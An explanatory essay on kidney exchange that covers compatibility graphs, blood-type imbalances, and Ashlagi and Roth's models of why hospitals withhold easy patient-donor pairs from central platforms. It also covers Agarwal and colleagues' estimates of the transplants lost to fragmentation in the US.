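# Gaming the Inputs of a Central Allocator: Kidney Exchange and Its Lessons for AI Systems

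## How a central allocator works and what its participants control

A central allocator is a program that collects reports from several parties and decides who gets what. Some cities use one to place pupils in schools, and some computing systems use one to divide processor time among jobs. The program works only with the reports it receives, and the participants who submit them have their own interests. A participant may leave out its easy cases and handle them privately, or overstate how badly it needs something. The program then optimises for the reported cases and needs instead of the real ones. Economists have studied this problem most closely in kidney exchange, where hospitals report patients and willing donors to a shared matching program but can also arrange transplants internally.

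### Swapping donors

A person whose kidneys have failed needs either dialysis, which filters the blood several times a week, or a transplant, which usually gives a longer and better life at lower cost. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 35,000 US patients join the waiting list each year, while there are only about 13,000 transplants from deceased donors and 5,500 from living ones. A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a spouse, sibling or friend may offer one, but about 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they hoped to help (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025, *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*).

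Compatibility depends on blood type and tissue type. Type A blood carries the protein A, type B carries B, type AB carries both and type O neither, and a patient cannot accept a kidney with a blood protein that the patient lacks. An O donor can therefore give to any blood type, while an O patient can accept a kidney only from an O donor. Tissue type depends on another set of proteins, the HLA antigens. Some patients have antibodies against many of these, and surgeons will normally not go ahead with a transplant if a blood test (the crossmatch) finds antibodies against the donor. A patient's panel reactive antibody (PRA) score is the percentage of donors in a representative population whom the patient's antibodies rule out. Highly sensitised patients are those whose antibodies rule out most donors; Agarwal and colleagues set the threshold at a score of 90.

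Kidney exchange starts with a pair made up of a patient and a willing but incompatible donor. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and another has type B blood and a type A donor. Each donor can give to the other pair's patient, so the two pairs trade. Three pairs can do the same in a ring, with each donor giving to the next pair's patient. F. T. Rapaport proposed the idea in 1986, and surgeons in South Korea carried out the first exchanges in 1991. The first in the United States took place in 2000 between two pairs at Rhode Island Hospital. An exchange that uses only one hospital's pairs is called an internal exchange.

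All the operations in a ring normally take place at the same time. *Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2004) explains that a donor might otherwise become unwilling to donate once the intended recipient has a kidney. In most countries no contract can bind a person to give up an organ. An exchange among k pairs needs 2k operating rooms and surgical teams, which means four for a two-way exchange and six for a three-way one. One illness or unexpected crossmatch result can stop the whole ring. Most programmes limit rings to three pairs.

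Chains relax the need for simultaneous surgeries, which can instead be spread over months. A chain begins with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger without having a patient who needs one. That kidney goes to the patient in one pair, whose donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so if a donor backs out, the chain breaks but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation began the first such chain in 2007, and it produced ten transplants over eight months. In *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*, Roth (2026) describes meeting its altruistic donor, Matt Jones, and its first bridge donor, Ron Bunnell. A bridge donor's patient has already received a kidney, and the donor gives later to start the next part of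 the chain.

The Alliance is a platform, meaning an organisation that runs a kidney exchange allocator for many hospitals. At the largest US platform, the National Kidney Registry, chains came to account for about 90% of transplants, and most chains included four or five transplants.

U.S. law forbids paying pairs and donors to join such a system. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) makes it a crime to transfer a human organ for "valuable consideration", punishable by a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Payments for surgery and transport, or for a donor's travel, housing and lost wages, do not count. For some years it was unclear whether a swap was itself a forbidden payment, since each donor gives a kidney so that someone else will give one back. In March 2007 the Justice Department concluded, in *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices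 Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e*, that it was not, and that December Congress added an exemption for paired donation to the statute. Kidney exchange is therefore a form of barter, in which a platform cannot pay a hospital to enroll a pair and mainly offers transplants in return.

### The compatibility graph

A platform's pool consists of all the pairs and donors that hospitals have reported. To choose among possible exchanges, the platform's software represents the pool as a compatibility graph. Each pair is a point, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A two-way or three-way exchange is a closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, and a chain is a path that starts from an altruistic donor.

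The optimiser's task is to choose cycles and chains that do not overlap, because each donor has one kidney to give and each patient needs one, and to make the total number of transplants as large as possible. With cycles alone the problem is short enough to write down. Let C be the set of all cycles with at most k pairs, let w(c) be the value of cycle c, and let x(c) equal 1 if the optimiser selects c and 0 if it does not:

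maximise Σ w(c)·x(c) over all c in C,

subject to: for every pair v, the sum of x(c) over the cycles that contain v is at most 1.

If w(c) is the number of pairs in the cycle, the total is the number of transplants. Many platforms use other weights, for instance to favour children or patients who are hard to match. Spain's national programme maximises, in order of priority, the number of transplants, the number of separate exchanges (which keeps each one short), the number of backup options in case something falls through, and a weighted score.

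A computer can solve the problem quickly for two-way exchanges. Allowing three-way exchanges makes it NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large pool, so platforms rely on specialised optimisation software. The selection is also provisional. Barkel and colleagues report that about 69% of the transplants selected in the UK programme between 2019 and 2023 went ahead.

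A pool of four pairs shows what the optimiser does and what it ignores. In this example from Ashlagi and Roth (2014), *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, hospital a has pairs a1 and a2, and hospital b has pairs b1 and b2. The arrows below are one way to draw the example.

| Pair | Its donor can give to the patient in |
|---|---|
| a1 | a2 or b1 |
| a2 | a1 |
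| b1 | b2 |
| b2 | a1 |

Only two cycles are possible. Pairs a1 and a2 can trade with each other, or a1, b1 and b2 can trade in a ring. Both cycles need a1, so the optimiser can choose only one, and it chooses the ring because that gives three transplants instead of two. Hospital a could have treated both of its patients without outside help, but now it treats only one. The objective does not take into account which hospital a pair belongs to.

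### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Pairs differ greatly in how much they help the pool, and blood type explains most of the difference. An A–O pair has a type A patient and a type O donor. Ashlagi and Roth sort the sixteen possible combinations into four groups. An over-demanded pair (A–O, B–O, AB–O, AB–A, AB–B) has a donor with a more useful blood type than its patient needs. An under-demanded pair (O–A, O–B, O–AB, A–AB, B–AB) seeks a scarcer kidney than it offers. In a self-demanded pair, patient and donor share a blood type. The remaining two combinations, A–B and B–A, can trade with each other, and Ashlagi and Roth call them reciprocally demanded.

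O is the most common blood type in the United States, at 48% of the population, compared with 34% for A, 14% for B and 4% for AB. But O donors are scarce in the pool because most of them never enter it. An O donor whose patient has type A gives that patient a kidney directly unless antibodies prevent it, whereas an A donor can never give a kidney to a type O patient.

If patients and donors came together at random, O–A and A–O couples would be equally common. All the O–A couples would be incompatible, but A–O couples would be incompatible only when their tissue types conflicted, which happens in 11% of unrelated couples by the estimate Ashlagi and Roth cite. Roughly nine O–A pairs would therefore enter the pool for every A–O pair. The actual ratio depends on who volunteers and which pairs hospitals report, but Agarwal and colleagues confirm from the National Kidney Registry's records that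 O–A pairs outnumber A–O pairs. Compatible couples can ease the shortage of A–O pairs by joining the pool in the hope of a younger or better-matched kidney. Some do, but Ashlagi and Roth wrote in 2014 that this had not become common practice.

The same imbalance fixes what each pair is worth to everyone else. Take a large pool with only types O and A, and let q stand for the number of pairs of each type. Agarwal and colleagues, who build on earlier theory by Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, give the number of possible transplants as

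q(O–O) + q(A–A) + 2·q(A–O).

Each coefficient is a marginal product, the number of extra transplants that one more submission makes possible. An additional A–O pair adds two, because it can trade with an O–A pair that would otherwise keep waiting. An additional A–A pair adds one, because it trades with another A–A pair. O–A pairs do not appear in the sum, so their coefficient is zero. An additional O–A pair only joins the queue for the same few A–O pairs.

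The formula leaves out antibodies, which also affect how easily a pair can be matched. An A–O pair is in the pool only because the patient has antibodies against the donor, so some of these patients are highly sensitised and hard to match, no matter how useful their donors are. The blood-type groups predict which pairs are easy to match on average, but they are wrong for some patients.

### What a hospital controls

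Patients and donors consent to surgery, but in the United States hospitals choose which pairs to report. In practice, the directors of their transplant programmes decide. Patients get most of their advice from the hospital's surgeons. No rule requires a hospital to use a platform, and most hospitals that take part in a national platform also match some patients outside it.

In 2004 Roth and colleagues set out to design a kidney exchange that gave consistent incentives to "patients, donors, and doctors". Each patient, with a doctor's help, ranked the available kidneys, and the designers initially worried that a patient might gain by giving a false ranking. They adapted a procedure from the theory of housing markets in which an honest ranking is always a best choice. New England surgeons they then talked to thought that patients should be indifferent among compatible kidneys from healthy donors,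 so the follow-up paper, *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* (2005), treats a kidney as either acceptable or not.

Laboratories later standardised the blood tests, sometimes at a central facility, which left less discretion over what to report. Meanwhile, kidney exchange spread from single hospitals to networks of hospitals. In 2014, Ashlagi and Roth wrote that the players were "not just (and perhaps not even) patients and their surgeons, but hospitals".

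Their model of the hospital's position is simple. Each hospital h has a set of pairs, V(h), and reports some or all of them. The allocator selects exchanges from everything that hospitals have reported. Each hospital then looks at its pairs that still lack a match, including any it never reported, and arranges whatever internal exchanges it can. In the working-paper version, Ashlagi and Roth (2013) write the hospital's payoff as

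u(h) = (its pairs that the allocator matches) + (its remaining pairs that it can match at home).

The second term causes the problem because it gives the hospital a use for a pair it withholds. In the model, a hospital cares only about how many of its own patients receive kidneys. This is a fairly generous simplification, since it ignores fees, paperwork and the cost of testing donors, which also discourage reporting.

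Three standards help in judging an allocator that faces participants like these.

An allocation is *individually rational* if every participant gets at least as much as it could obtain on its own. For hospitals, this means the allocation matches at least as many of each hospital's pairs as the hospital could match internally. The three-way ring in the four-pair example is not individually rational, because hospital a gets one transplant and could have had two by matching its pairs internally.

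A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can do better than by reporting fully and truthfully, whatever the others do. For a hospital h, this means that u(h) when it reports all of V(h) is at least as large as when it reports any smaller set, for every possible set of reports from the other hospitals. For example, a rule that carries out only each hospital's best internal exchanges is strategyproof, because a hospital gains nothing by hiding a pair. But this rule also rules out every exchange between hospitals, so strategyproofness has little value by itself.

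An *approximate equilibrium* is a weaker requirement than strategyproofness. Each participant expects to gain at most a very small amount, ε, by changing its report, given that the others report truthfully. If ε is 0.01 and a hospital expects six transplants from reporting everything, no other report can bring it more than 6.01 on average. The hospital does not know which pairs the others have, so this standard, unlike strategyproofness, relies on some knowledge of what pools usually look like.

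Individual rationality alone does not ensure that hospitals report all their patient-donor pairs. Even if a hospital is guaranteed to do no worse by participating than it would on its own, it may do better by reporting only some of its pairs than by reporting all of them.

A participant can manipulate its report by withholding or misreporting. Withholding means leaving out cases or resources it has, such as an A–O pair or an altruistic donor. Misreporting means stating something false about a case, such as its urgency, need or chance of success. In kidney exchange, withholding is easier because the platform has no list of the pairs in a hospital's clinic to check the report against, whereas a false blood type would be discovered at the crossmatch or sooner. Hospitals also keep some control over the pairs they report, because patients and doctors may limit which donors they will accept and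 may turn down a proposed transplant.

Hospitals in Ashlagi and Roth's model can withhold patient-donor pairs, but they cannot invent pairs or lie about them. A rule that is strategyproof in that model therefore protects only against withholding. A participant might still gain by inflating its claims if no laboratory checks them.

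## Why it pays a hospital to hold back its easy cases

In the four-pair example, hospital a can avoid the three-way ring that lost it a transplant, because Ashlagi and Roth's payoff formula also counts the pairs the hospital matches internally afterwards. It has four options for what to report, and it chooses one before the optimiser runs.

| Hospital a reports | The allocator chooses | Transplants at a | Transplants at b | Total |
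|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | the ring a1, b1, b2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| only a1 | the ring a1, b1, b2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| only a2 | nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| neither | nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If hospital a withholds pair a1, the donor in b2 has nobody to give to, so the pool contains no cycle. Hospital a then carries out its internal exchange. It loses nothing by reporting a2, so it can take part in the platform while holding back only a1. By doing so, it gains one transplant, while hospital b loses two.

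Some platforms gave internal exchanges extra weight in the optimiser's objective. Ashlagi and Roth did not think this solved the problem, because a bonus does not guarantee a hospital the exchanges it could do alone or ensure that the platform uses the pairs involved well.

The example is deliberately extreme, and it depends on the ring. If the platform allows only two-way exchanges, it can always reach the maximum total while giving every hospital at least as many transplants as it could do alone. *Opting Into Optimal Matchings* (Blum, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2016) also allows longer cycles. It takes an arbitrary compatibility graph and assigns the pairs to hospitals at random. Under certain conditions, any given optimal matching is then likely to give each hospital what it could get by staying out, apart from shortfalls that are small relative to the whole. A hospital with many pairs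 is therefore unlikely to do much worse by joining with all of them than by staying out, but it can still gain by reporting only some of them.

### An easy pair and a hard pair in a large pool

Suppose a hospital has one A–O pair and one O–A pair that can trade with each other, and every other hospital reports all its pairs. The allocator maximises the number of transplants and breaks ties at random. Ashlagi and Roth use this rule as a simplified model of what platforms were doing.

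If the hospital reports both pairs and the pool is large, the A–O pair is almost certain to find a match. The O–A pair has to compete with all the other O–A pairs for a limited number of O donors. Let p be its chance of success. The two options then compare as follows:

report both: 1 + p

keep both at home: 2

The hospital expects more transplants from withholding the pairs whenever p is below 1. If the pool had nine O–A pairs for every A–O pair, as random couples would produce, p would be about one in nine, and the hospital would expect roughly 1.1 transplants from reporting the pairs and 2 from withholding them.

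A hospital's gain from holding back its easy cases does not fade as the platform grows, even though each hospital then matters less. Ashlagi and Roth (2011) prove this with a B–O pair and an O–B pair in *Individual Rationality and Participation in Large Scale, Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange*, an early version of the 2014 paper. However many hospitals join, at least a constant fraction of the O–B pairs goes unmatched, so the gain stays above a fixed size. Full reporting is therefore not even an approximate equilibrium.

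An A–O pair adds two transplants to a large pool, and an O–A pair adds none. If a hospital matches the two pairs with each other internally, they also produce two transplants. The total is therefore the same, but the hospital has moved its own O–A patient ahead of O–A patients at other hospitals.

A hospital reduces the total number of transplants when it matches an over-demanded pair with a partner that did not need it. For example, a hospital might trade its A–O pair with an A–A pair. Ashlagi and Roth count this as two transplants instead of four, because each pair could have joined a separate two-way exchange, the A–O pair with an O–A pair and the A–A pair with another A–A pair. The count of four somewhat overstates the loss in a large pool, where the other A–A pair would probably find a different partner. By the marginal products given earlier, the two pairs would have added three transplants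 to the pool, so the net loss is one.

A hospital that counts only its own transplants has little reason to make that trade if the pool is large, because the allocator would almost certainly match both pairs anyway. It has a reason if the pool is small enough to leave easy pairs unmatched, or if it finds an internal exchange simpler to organise. With rarer pairs, an internal trade can give the hospital more transplants but reduce the total. An AB–O pair can produce three transplants in an exchange with an O–A pair and an A–AB pair. A hospital with both an AB–O pair and an O–AB pair can instead trade them internally and get two transplants. If it reported both pairs, it could expect only one, because O–AB pairs go unmatched when the allocator maximises the total. But AB–O pairs make up only about 1% of the pool in Ashlagi and Roth's simulations.

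### Keeping one pair in reserve

Ashlagi and Roth showed in the 2011 version of their paper that hospitals could still gain by withholding pairs under an obvious fix, which guarantees each hospital as many matched pairs as it could match alone. The allocator first works out that number for each hospital, then maximises the total number of matched pairs subject to the guarantees.

In the first counterexample, a hospital has one A–O pair, one O–A pair and two A–A pairs. Its largest internal exchange is a ring of the A–O pair and the two A–A pairs. If it reports all four pairs, the guarantee secures those three transplants, and the O–A pair is matched with probability p, for an expected total of 3 + p. If it reports only the two A–A pairs, it can trade the A–O pair with the O–A pair at home for two transplants, and a large pool will almost certainly match both A–A pairs, for a total of 4. Withholding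 pays because the guarantee covers the A–A pairs, which did not need it, and leaves out the O–A pair.

The allocator could instead promise each hospital at least as many matches for its under-demanded pairs as the hospital could arrange alone, since these are the pairs that compete for a match. This closes the first loophole but leaves a subtler one.

Suppose the hospital has one A–O pair, a1, and two O–A pairs, a2 and a3. (These are not the pairs from the four-pair example.) Pair a1 can trade with a2 or a3, but not both. If the hospital reports all three, the allocator matches a1 and guarantees a match for one O–A pair, say a2. The other, a3, has the usual chance p of a match, so the hospital's expected payoff is 2 + p.

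Now the hospital reports a2 and a3 but leaves out a1. Each O–A pair has a chance p of being matched centrally, and the hospital waits for the result.

| The allocator matches | Probability | What the hospital does with a1 | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| both a2 and a3 | p² | has no partner for it | 2 |
| exactly one of them | 2p(1 − p) | trades it with the other | 3 |
| neither | (1 − p)² | trades it with either one | 2 |

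The expected payoff is 2 plus the probability of the middle row:

2 + 2p(1 − p).

This is larger than 2 + p whenever p is below one half. In Ashlagi and Roth's model, p is likely to be below one half, because patients on average have antibodies against fewer than half of donors, which makes O–A pairs at least twice as common as A–O pairs.

Holding back a1 helps the hospital because it can still use a1 after the central match, which works like a lottery for O–A pairs. If the hospital reports a1, one of its O–A pairs is guaranteed a match and only the other enters the lottery. If it holds a1 back, both pairs enter, and it can then use a1 to match one that lost. The Bonus mechanism, which Ashlagi and Roth propose, gives the hospital both chances in the lottery even when it reports a1.

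The gain is p(1 − 2p), which is much smaller than in the two-pair case and never more than one eighth of a transplant. At p = 1/9, the hospital expects about 2.20 transplants if it holds a1 back and 2.11 if it reports a1. In these examples, a guarantee for under-demanded pairs therefore removes most of the incentive to hold pairs back, but the remaining incentive does not shrink as the pool grows.

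Withholding pairs would also be hard to police, because the hospital has said nothing false and the two pairs it reported do need matches. The problem is not limited to medicine. Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues (2010), in *Mix and Match*, describe it for any graph whose points belong to self-interested agents. Each agent can hide some of its points and later pair them privately with its own points that the central match left unmatched.

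### When every hospital withholds

Ashlagi and Roth simulated how withholding affects the total. Their program drew a patient and a donor at random using US blood-type frequencies and gave the patient a PRA score from a realistic distribution. It discarded compatible pairs, since they would go straight to a transplant, and kept drawing until each hospital had its pairs, 10 on average. Exchanges could include up to three pairs, and the allocator picked at random among the largest allocations. Ashlagi and Roth ran 500 trials for each setting.

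In the comparison, a hospital either reported all its pairs or found the largest set it could match internally, kept that set, and reported the rest. The totals in the third column include the transplants that hospitals carried out internally.

| Hospitals | Transplants if all report fully | Transplants if all withhold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.44 | 44.79 | 14.6% |
| 12 | 64.19 | 55.26 | 13.9% |
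| 14 | 76.72 | 66.18 | 13.7% |
| 16 | 88.81 | 76.89 | 13.4% |

The loss is about three quarters of a transplant per hospital. Yet a single hospital gained, on average, by withholding when all the others reported fully, and gained even more when the others withheld too.

The shortage of O donors probably explains the second result. When other hospitals keep their A–O pairs, fewer O kidneys reach the pool, and an O–A pair is less likely to be matched there. A hospital then gains less from reporting its pairs, while an internal exchange is worth the same as before, so withholding by some hospitals gives the others more reason to withhold.

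This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hospital does better by withholding its easy cases whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if everyone had reported fully. With ten hospitals, the average hospital gets 5.2 transplants if everyone reports fully and 4.5 if everyone withholds. No hospital can get back to 5.2 by changing only its own behaviour.

The size of the loss depends on the set-up. In the 2011 version, hospitals had between 8 and 14 pairs each, and the loss fell from 14% with 12 hospitals to 8% with 20. With only two-way exchanges, it was about 8% throughout. Full reporting produced more transplants in every setting, but the percentages vary too much to apply to a national pool.

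The simulated hospitals also follow a crude strategy of keeping every pair they can match internally. For example, they match an A–O pair with an A–A pair even when the allocator would probably have matched both. A hospital that calculated more carefully would keep fewer pairs and might do less damage. The simulations compare two fixed strategies and do not show what hospitals would settle on if each kept adjusting its report in response to the others'.

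*Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019) studies exchanges between countries using the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Some outcomes with the most transplants are not equilibria. But if the players care only about the number of transplants, there are strategies that in practice lead to an equilibrium with the most transplants. So the conflict between private and common interest depends partly on which of several equally good allocations the players reach.

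### Free riding on the pool

Economists call this behaviour free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Ashlagi and Roth compare a marketplace to a public good, because each trader who brings something useful improves everyone else's opportunities. Traders are tempted to bring only the goods that are hard to sell and to trade the easy ones locally. Ashlagi and Roth cite the US job market for gastroenterologists, where a national marketplace broke up into small local ones and hospitals increasingly filled their training posts with local candidates, often their own.

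Hospitals benefit greatly from pooling their pairs for kidney exchange. In the 2011 simulations, two hospitals with about 11 pairs each could do about 50% more transplants together than separately. With 22 such hospitals, the increase was almost 300%. A hospital would therefore lose a great deal by leaving the platform. It does best by staying in, sending its hard pairs, and letting the other hospitals supply the O donors.

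According to a 2020 review by Roth and colleagues, a hospital that enrolls only under-demanded pairs creates no extra transplants, and each time one of its patients gets a kidney, a similar patient elsewhere goes without. The hospital still sees its own patients receive transplants through the platform, so its participation looks like a success to the hospital.

### What the model leaves out

As a first approximation, it is reasonable to assume that a hospital cares only about its own number of transplants, since it earns revenue from each one and its surgeons are responsible for their own patients. This assumption leaves out any concern for patients elsewhere, which would make hospitals report more pairs. It also treats all of a hospital's patients alike, but a surgeon may care more about one patient who has been waiting for years than about the total, and may withhold or report a pair for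 that patient's sake.

The model has no altruistic donors or chains, although chains later came to dominate US kidney exchange. A hospital can keep an altruistic donor, another easy case, and start a chain among its own pairs. The large-pool results also fit ordinary patients better than highly sensitised ones, who may have very few compatible donors however large the pool is. An A–O pair with such a patient is hard to match internally, so the hospital gains little by keeping it. Real pools contain many highly sensitised patients, which Ashlagi and Roth attribute partly to hospitals matching their easier patients internally instead of submitting them to the platform.

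The model is also static, with all the pairs present at once and the allocator run a single time. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) points out that most of this literature likewise does not follow patients who arrive over time and may drop out before they get an organ.

The simplest reason to withhold is probably stronger when pairs arrive over time. The 2020 review notes that under-demanded pairs pile up in a pool, so a newly arrived A–O pair can usually trade at once with one of the many O–A pairs already waiting. If the hospital reports its A–O pair, the allocator will probably match it with another hospital's O–A pair, while the hospital's own O–A patient keeps waiting. The effect on the reserve strategy is less clear. A hospital that holds back an A–O pair until it sees which of its O–A pairs the allocator has chosen keeps the A–O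 patient on dialysis longer, and the payoff formula doesn't account for that harm.

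## What US data show about hospitals and the national platforms

The hospitals in Ashlagi and Roth's simulations withheld pairs because the simulation's rules made them. To see what real hospitals do, Agarwal and colleagues collected the federal records of every kidney transplant in the United States from January 2008 to early December 2014. They also obtained files from the three largest platforms: the National Kidney Registry, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, and a pilot programme run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that managed the national transplant system.

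The federal records mark 4,377 transplants as part of a kidney exchange, but they do not name the platform, if any, that arranged it. The platforms' files list 1,400 transplants, 1,193 of them from the National Kidney Registry. Because all the files were anonymous, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) linked them by the date and hospital of each transplant and the blood type, sex and HLA antigens of the donor and patient. They found a federal record for 94% of the platforms' transplants. The UNOS file shares identification codes with the federal one, so they could check the method on that file, and they found one wrong link (*Online Appendix*). The study treats the other 6% of the platforms' transplants, about 84, as if no platform had arranged them, which could change the percentages below by at most two points.

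### Most exchanges stayed inside one hospital

In 62% of exchange transplants, the donor and patient had surgery at the same hospital and none of the three platforms was involved. More than 100 hospitals carried out exchanges outside the platforms. The National Kidney Registry, by far the largest of the three, arranged about a third of all exchange transplants in 2014.

Only 41.4% of the hospitals that did kidney exchanges did any transplants through the registry, and those hospitals did 59.1% of their exchange transplants through it. Including the other two platforms hardly changes this pattern, because few hospitals belonged to more than one platform.

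When a platform did choose the matches, donor and patient were usually at different hospitals. The software searched for the largest total number of transplants, which usually required pairs from several hospitals. The platforms did not generally favour exchanges between hospitals, so this pattern is a reason to suspect that hospitals working alone were missing transplants.

### Easy pairs stayed at home

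The blood types of donors and patients give more direct evidence. O patients can receive kidneys only from O donors, so an allocator that maximises transplants will normally give O kidneys to O patients. The main exception is a highly sensitised patient of another blood type who has no other compatible donor.

| | National Kidney Registry | Internal exchanges outside the platforms |
|---|---|---|
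| Transplants, 2008–2014 | 1,118 | 2,719 |
| Donors with type O blood | 41.1% | 49.9% |
| Patients with type O blood | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| O donors whose kidney went to a non-O patient | 6.5% | 22.8% |
| Patients' mean PRA score | 35.0 | 17.6 |
| Patients with a PRA score above 90 | 16.4% | 5.1% |

In internal exchanges, hospitals gave more than a fifth of their O kidneys to non-O patients, who could have accepted another blood type. Highly sensitised patients do not explain this, because they received almost none of those kidneys. By contrast, they received about half of the O kidneys that the registry gave to non-O patients.

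Agarwal and colleagues also looked for differences in transplant quality that might justify matching a pair within its own hospital. Donors in internal and registry transplants were about the same age and weight, and tissue matches were about equally good. Patients who received a kidney through the registry had spent about two months longer on dialysis, out of an average of nearly three years, but they were also harder to match.

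If each O kidney given to a non-O patient meant one fewer transplant, hospitals would have produced about 250 more transplants over the seven years by using O donors as well as the registry did. This estimate counts only the waste visible in the blood types of completed transplants, so it leaves out pairs that a hospital could not match at all.

The registry matched over-demanded pairs with few antibodies only about 80% of the time, because some proposed transplants fell through and some pairs left before a match appeared. A hospital that submits two such pairs can therefore expect 1.6 transplants, while exchanging kidneys between them internally gives it 2 if the final blood tests go well. This weakens the conclusion of the previous section's large-pool theory, in which a hospital that counts only its own transplants has little reason to match two easy pairs internally because the allocator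 would almost certainly match both. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the same two pairs would have added just under three transplants to the platform.

The incentive is stronger when one of the pairs is hard to match. The registry matched under-demanded pairs with few antibodies about 36% of the time. A hospital with one A–O pair and one O–A pair could therefore expect about 1.16 transplants from submitting both (0.80 + 0.36), compared with 2 from matching them internally.

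### The mix of pairs in the pool

Between April 2012 and December 2014, hospitals registered 1,265 pairs, 164 altruistic donors and 501 patients without a donor. Of the pairs, 13.8% were over-demanded and 41.9% were under-demanded. Among the pairs, 58.6% of patients had type O blood, but only 31.9% of donors did. The patients' mean PRA score was 48.8, so on average they had antibodies against nearly half of all donors.

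The 13.8% is not by itself evidence of withholding, because most easy couples never need an exchange. If patients and donors came together at random, with the blood-type frequencies and the 11% rate of tissue conflicts given earlier, about 7% of the incompatible pairs would be over-demanded and about 62% under-demanded. The registry had more easy pairs than this benchmark. The benchmark is crude, because the registry's patients had many more antibodies than average patients, which makes an A–O couple more likely to need an exchange. Still, the pool would contain few A–O pairs even if hospitals reported every pair.

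Comparing the two groups of completed transplants gives better evidence. Half of the donors in internal exchanges had type O blood, compared with less than a third of the donors in pairs that hospitals sent to the registry. Patients in internal exchanges had about half the mean antibody score of patients who received a kidney through the registry. Part of this gap would exist regardless of motive, since a hospital with only a few pairs can match only the easy ones. But the effect on other hospitals is the same, because the easy pairs are gone before the platform's software runs.

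The appendix also shows that, among the registry's members, hospitals that sent it a larger share of their donors submitted patients with lower antibody scores. This is consistent with less committed members submitting mainly the patients they could not match themselves. If hospitals had relied on the registry because their patients were unusually hard to match, the pattern would have been the opposite.

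### How many transplants small pools lose

To estimate how many transplants are lost to fragmentation, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know how many a pool of a given size can produce. Economists call this relationship a production function, which gives the output for any quantity of inputs. Here the inputs are the patients and donors who arrive each year, and the output is the number of transplants.

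Economists usually estimate a production function by comparing many firms, but this team had detailed records from only one large platform, so they built a simulation of the registry instead. One of them, Itai Ashlagi, had written matching software for several platforms and had worked with the registry, so the team knew the weights the registry used. Each simulated day has four steps.

1. New patients and donors arrive. The simulation draws them at random from the 1,930 real submissions, at an average of about two a day.
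2. An optimiser proposes cycles of up to three pairs, and chains, with extra weight for patients and donors who are hard to match.
3. Doctors and patients review each proposal, and laboratories then test the blood. Each stage takes two weeks and stops some transplants. The article puts the failure rate at one-fifth per stage and the appendix at 25%. One failure cancels a whole cycle, while a chain normally goes ahead up to the point of failure.
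4. Some patients and donors leave without a transplant, at rates estimated from the registry's records.

The simulation discards the first 2,000 days so that the starting pool doesn't affect the result, then averages the number of transplants per day over a long run. To study a smaller platform, the economists lowered the arrival rate and kept the same mix of patients and donors.

They had no records of refusals or of the length of each stage, so they chose the values that best reproduced the registry's results. The fit is good on the main points. The simulation matches 57% of patients in pairs, against 56% in reality, and the average chain has 4.8 transplants, against 4.9. But patients in pairs who received a kidney waited an average of 105 days in the simulation, against 147 in reality, and the simulation found a recipient for 88% of altruistic donors, against 79% in reality.

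A pool's output per donor rises steeply with size at first and then levels off.

| Pool | Donors arriving per year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital larger than 90% of the others | 27 | 0.29 |
| Methodist Hospital, San Antonio (the largest) | 109 | 0.42 |
| Half the registry's size | about 265 | 0.46 |
| The registry | about 530 | 0.51 |
| Twice the registry's size | about 1,070 | 0.55 |

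Pool size matters so much because a patient needs a donor who passes both the blood-type and the tissue tests, and a pool of nine donors rarely contains one. Once a pool receives several hundred donors a year, doubling it barely raises the number of transplants per donor. The other two national platforms produced about 0.40 transplants per donor, less than San Antonio did alone.

To estimate the national loss, the economists start from the number of internal exchange transplants at each hospital. They use the curve above to infer how many donors the hospital had, then calculate how many transplants those donors would have produced at the registry's rate. A hospital with nine donors a year produces about 1.4 transplants but would produce about 4.6 at the registry's rate, so it loses about three a year. San Antonio loses about ten a year.

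In the baseline estimate, the 164 hospitals together lose 500 transplants a year. US hospitals did about 800 exchange transplants a year at the time, 465 of them between patients and donors at the same hospital. The lost transplants would be worth more than $500 million a year, including about $150 million in savings on medical care. The 42 hospitals that did the most exchanges account for about half of the loss because they handled far more donors than small hospitals did, even though they made better use of them.

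### How far to trust the estimate

This calculation is weak because it infers the number of donors at a hospital from the transplants the hospital carried out. A hospital that did one or two internal exchanges a year might really have had nine donors, most of whom never gave a kidney. Or it might have had two pairs that happened to be able to exchange kidneys with each other, and lost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues consider four ways the baseline could be wrong.

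A hospital's own pairs may differ from those it sends to the registry. The economists therefore repeated the calculation using the mix of pairs from the quarter of members that relied on the registry most, which gave a loss of 432 transplants, and the mix from the quarter that relied on it least, which gave 645. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth if heavy users submit nearly all their pairs, because their submissions would then resemble an ordinary hospital's pool.

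Many hospitals also worked with national platforms. The baseline overstates the loss from a member that matches its easy pairs at home and sends the rest to the registry, because it treats the rest as wasted. It can also understate the loss, because a member's internal exchanges may come from a larger pool of donors than the calculation assumes. Leaving out every hospital that used the registry cuts the loss to 244. Some of the remaining hospitals belonged to UNOS or the Alliance, and if all of their exchanges were as efficient as those platforms, the loss falls to 144.

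That last figure is too low. Two-thirds of the exchange transplants at those hospitals took place within a single hospital, and the calculation assumes that the registry's own members lost nothing. Including losses at only the 17 members that used the registry least brings the total to about 247. The economists use 240 as a cautious estimate, which is 30% of the exchange transplants performed. The baseline of 500 is 63%.

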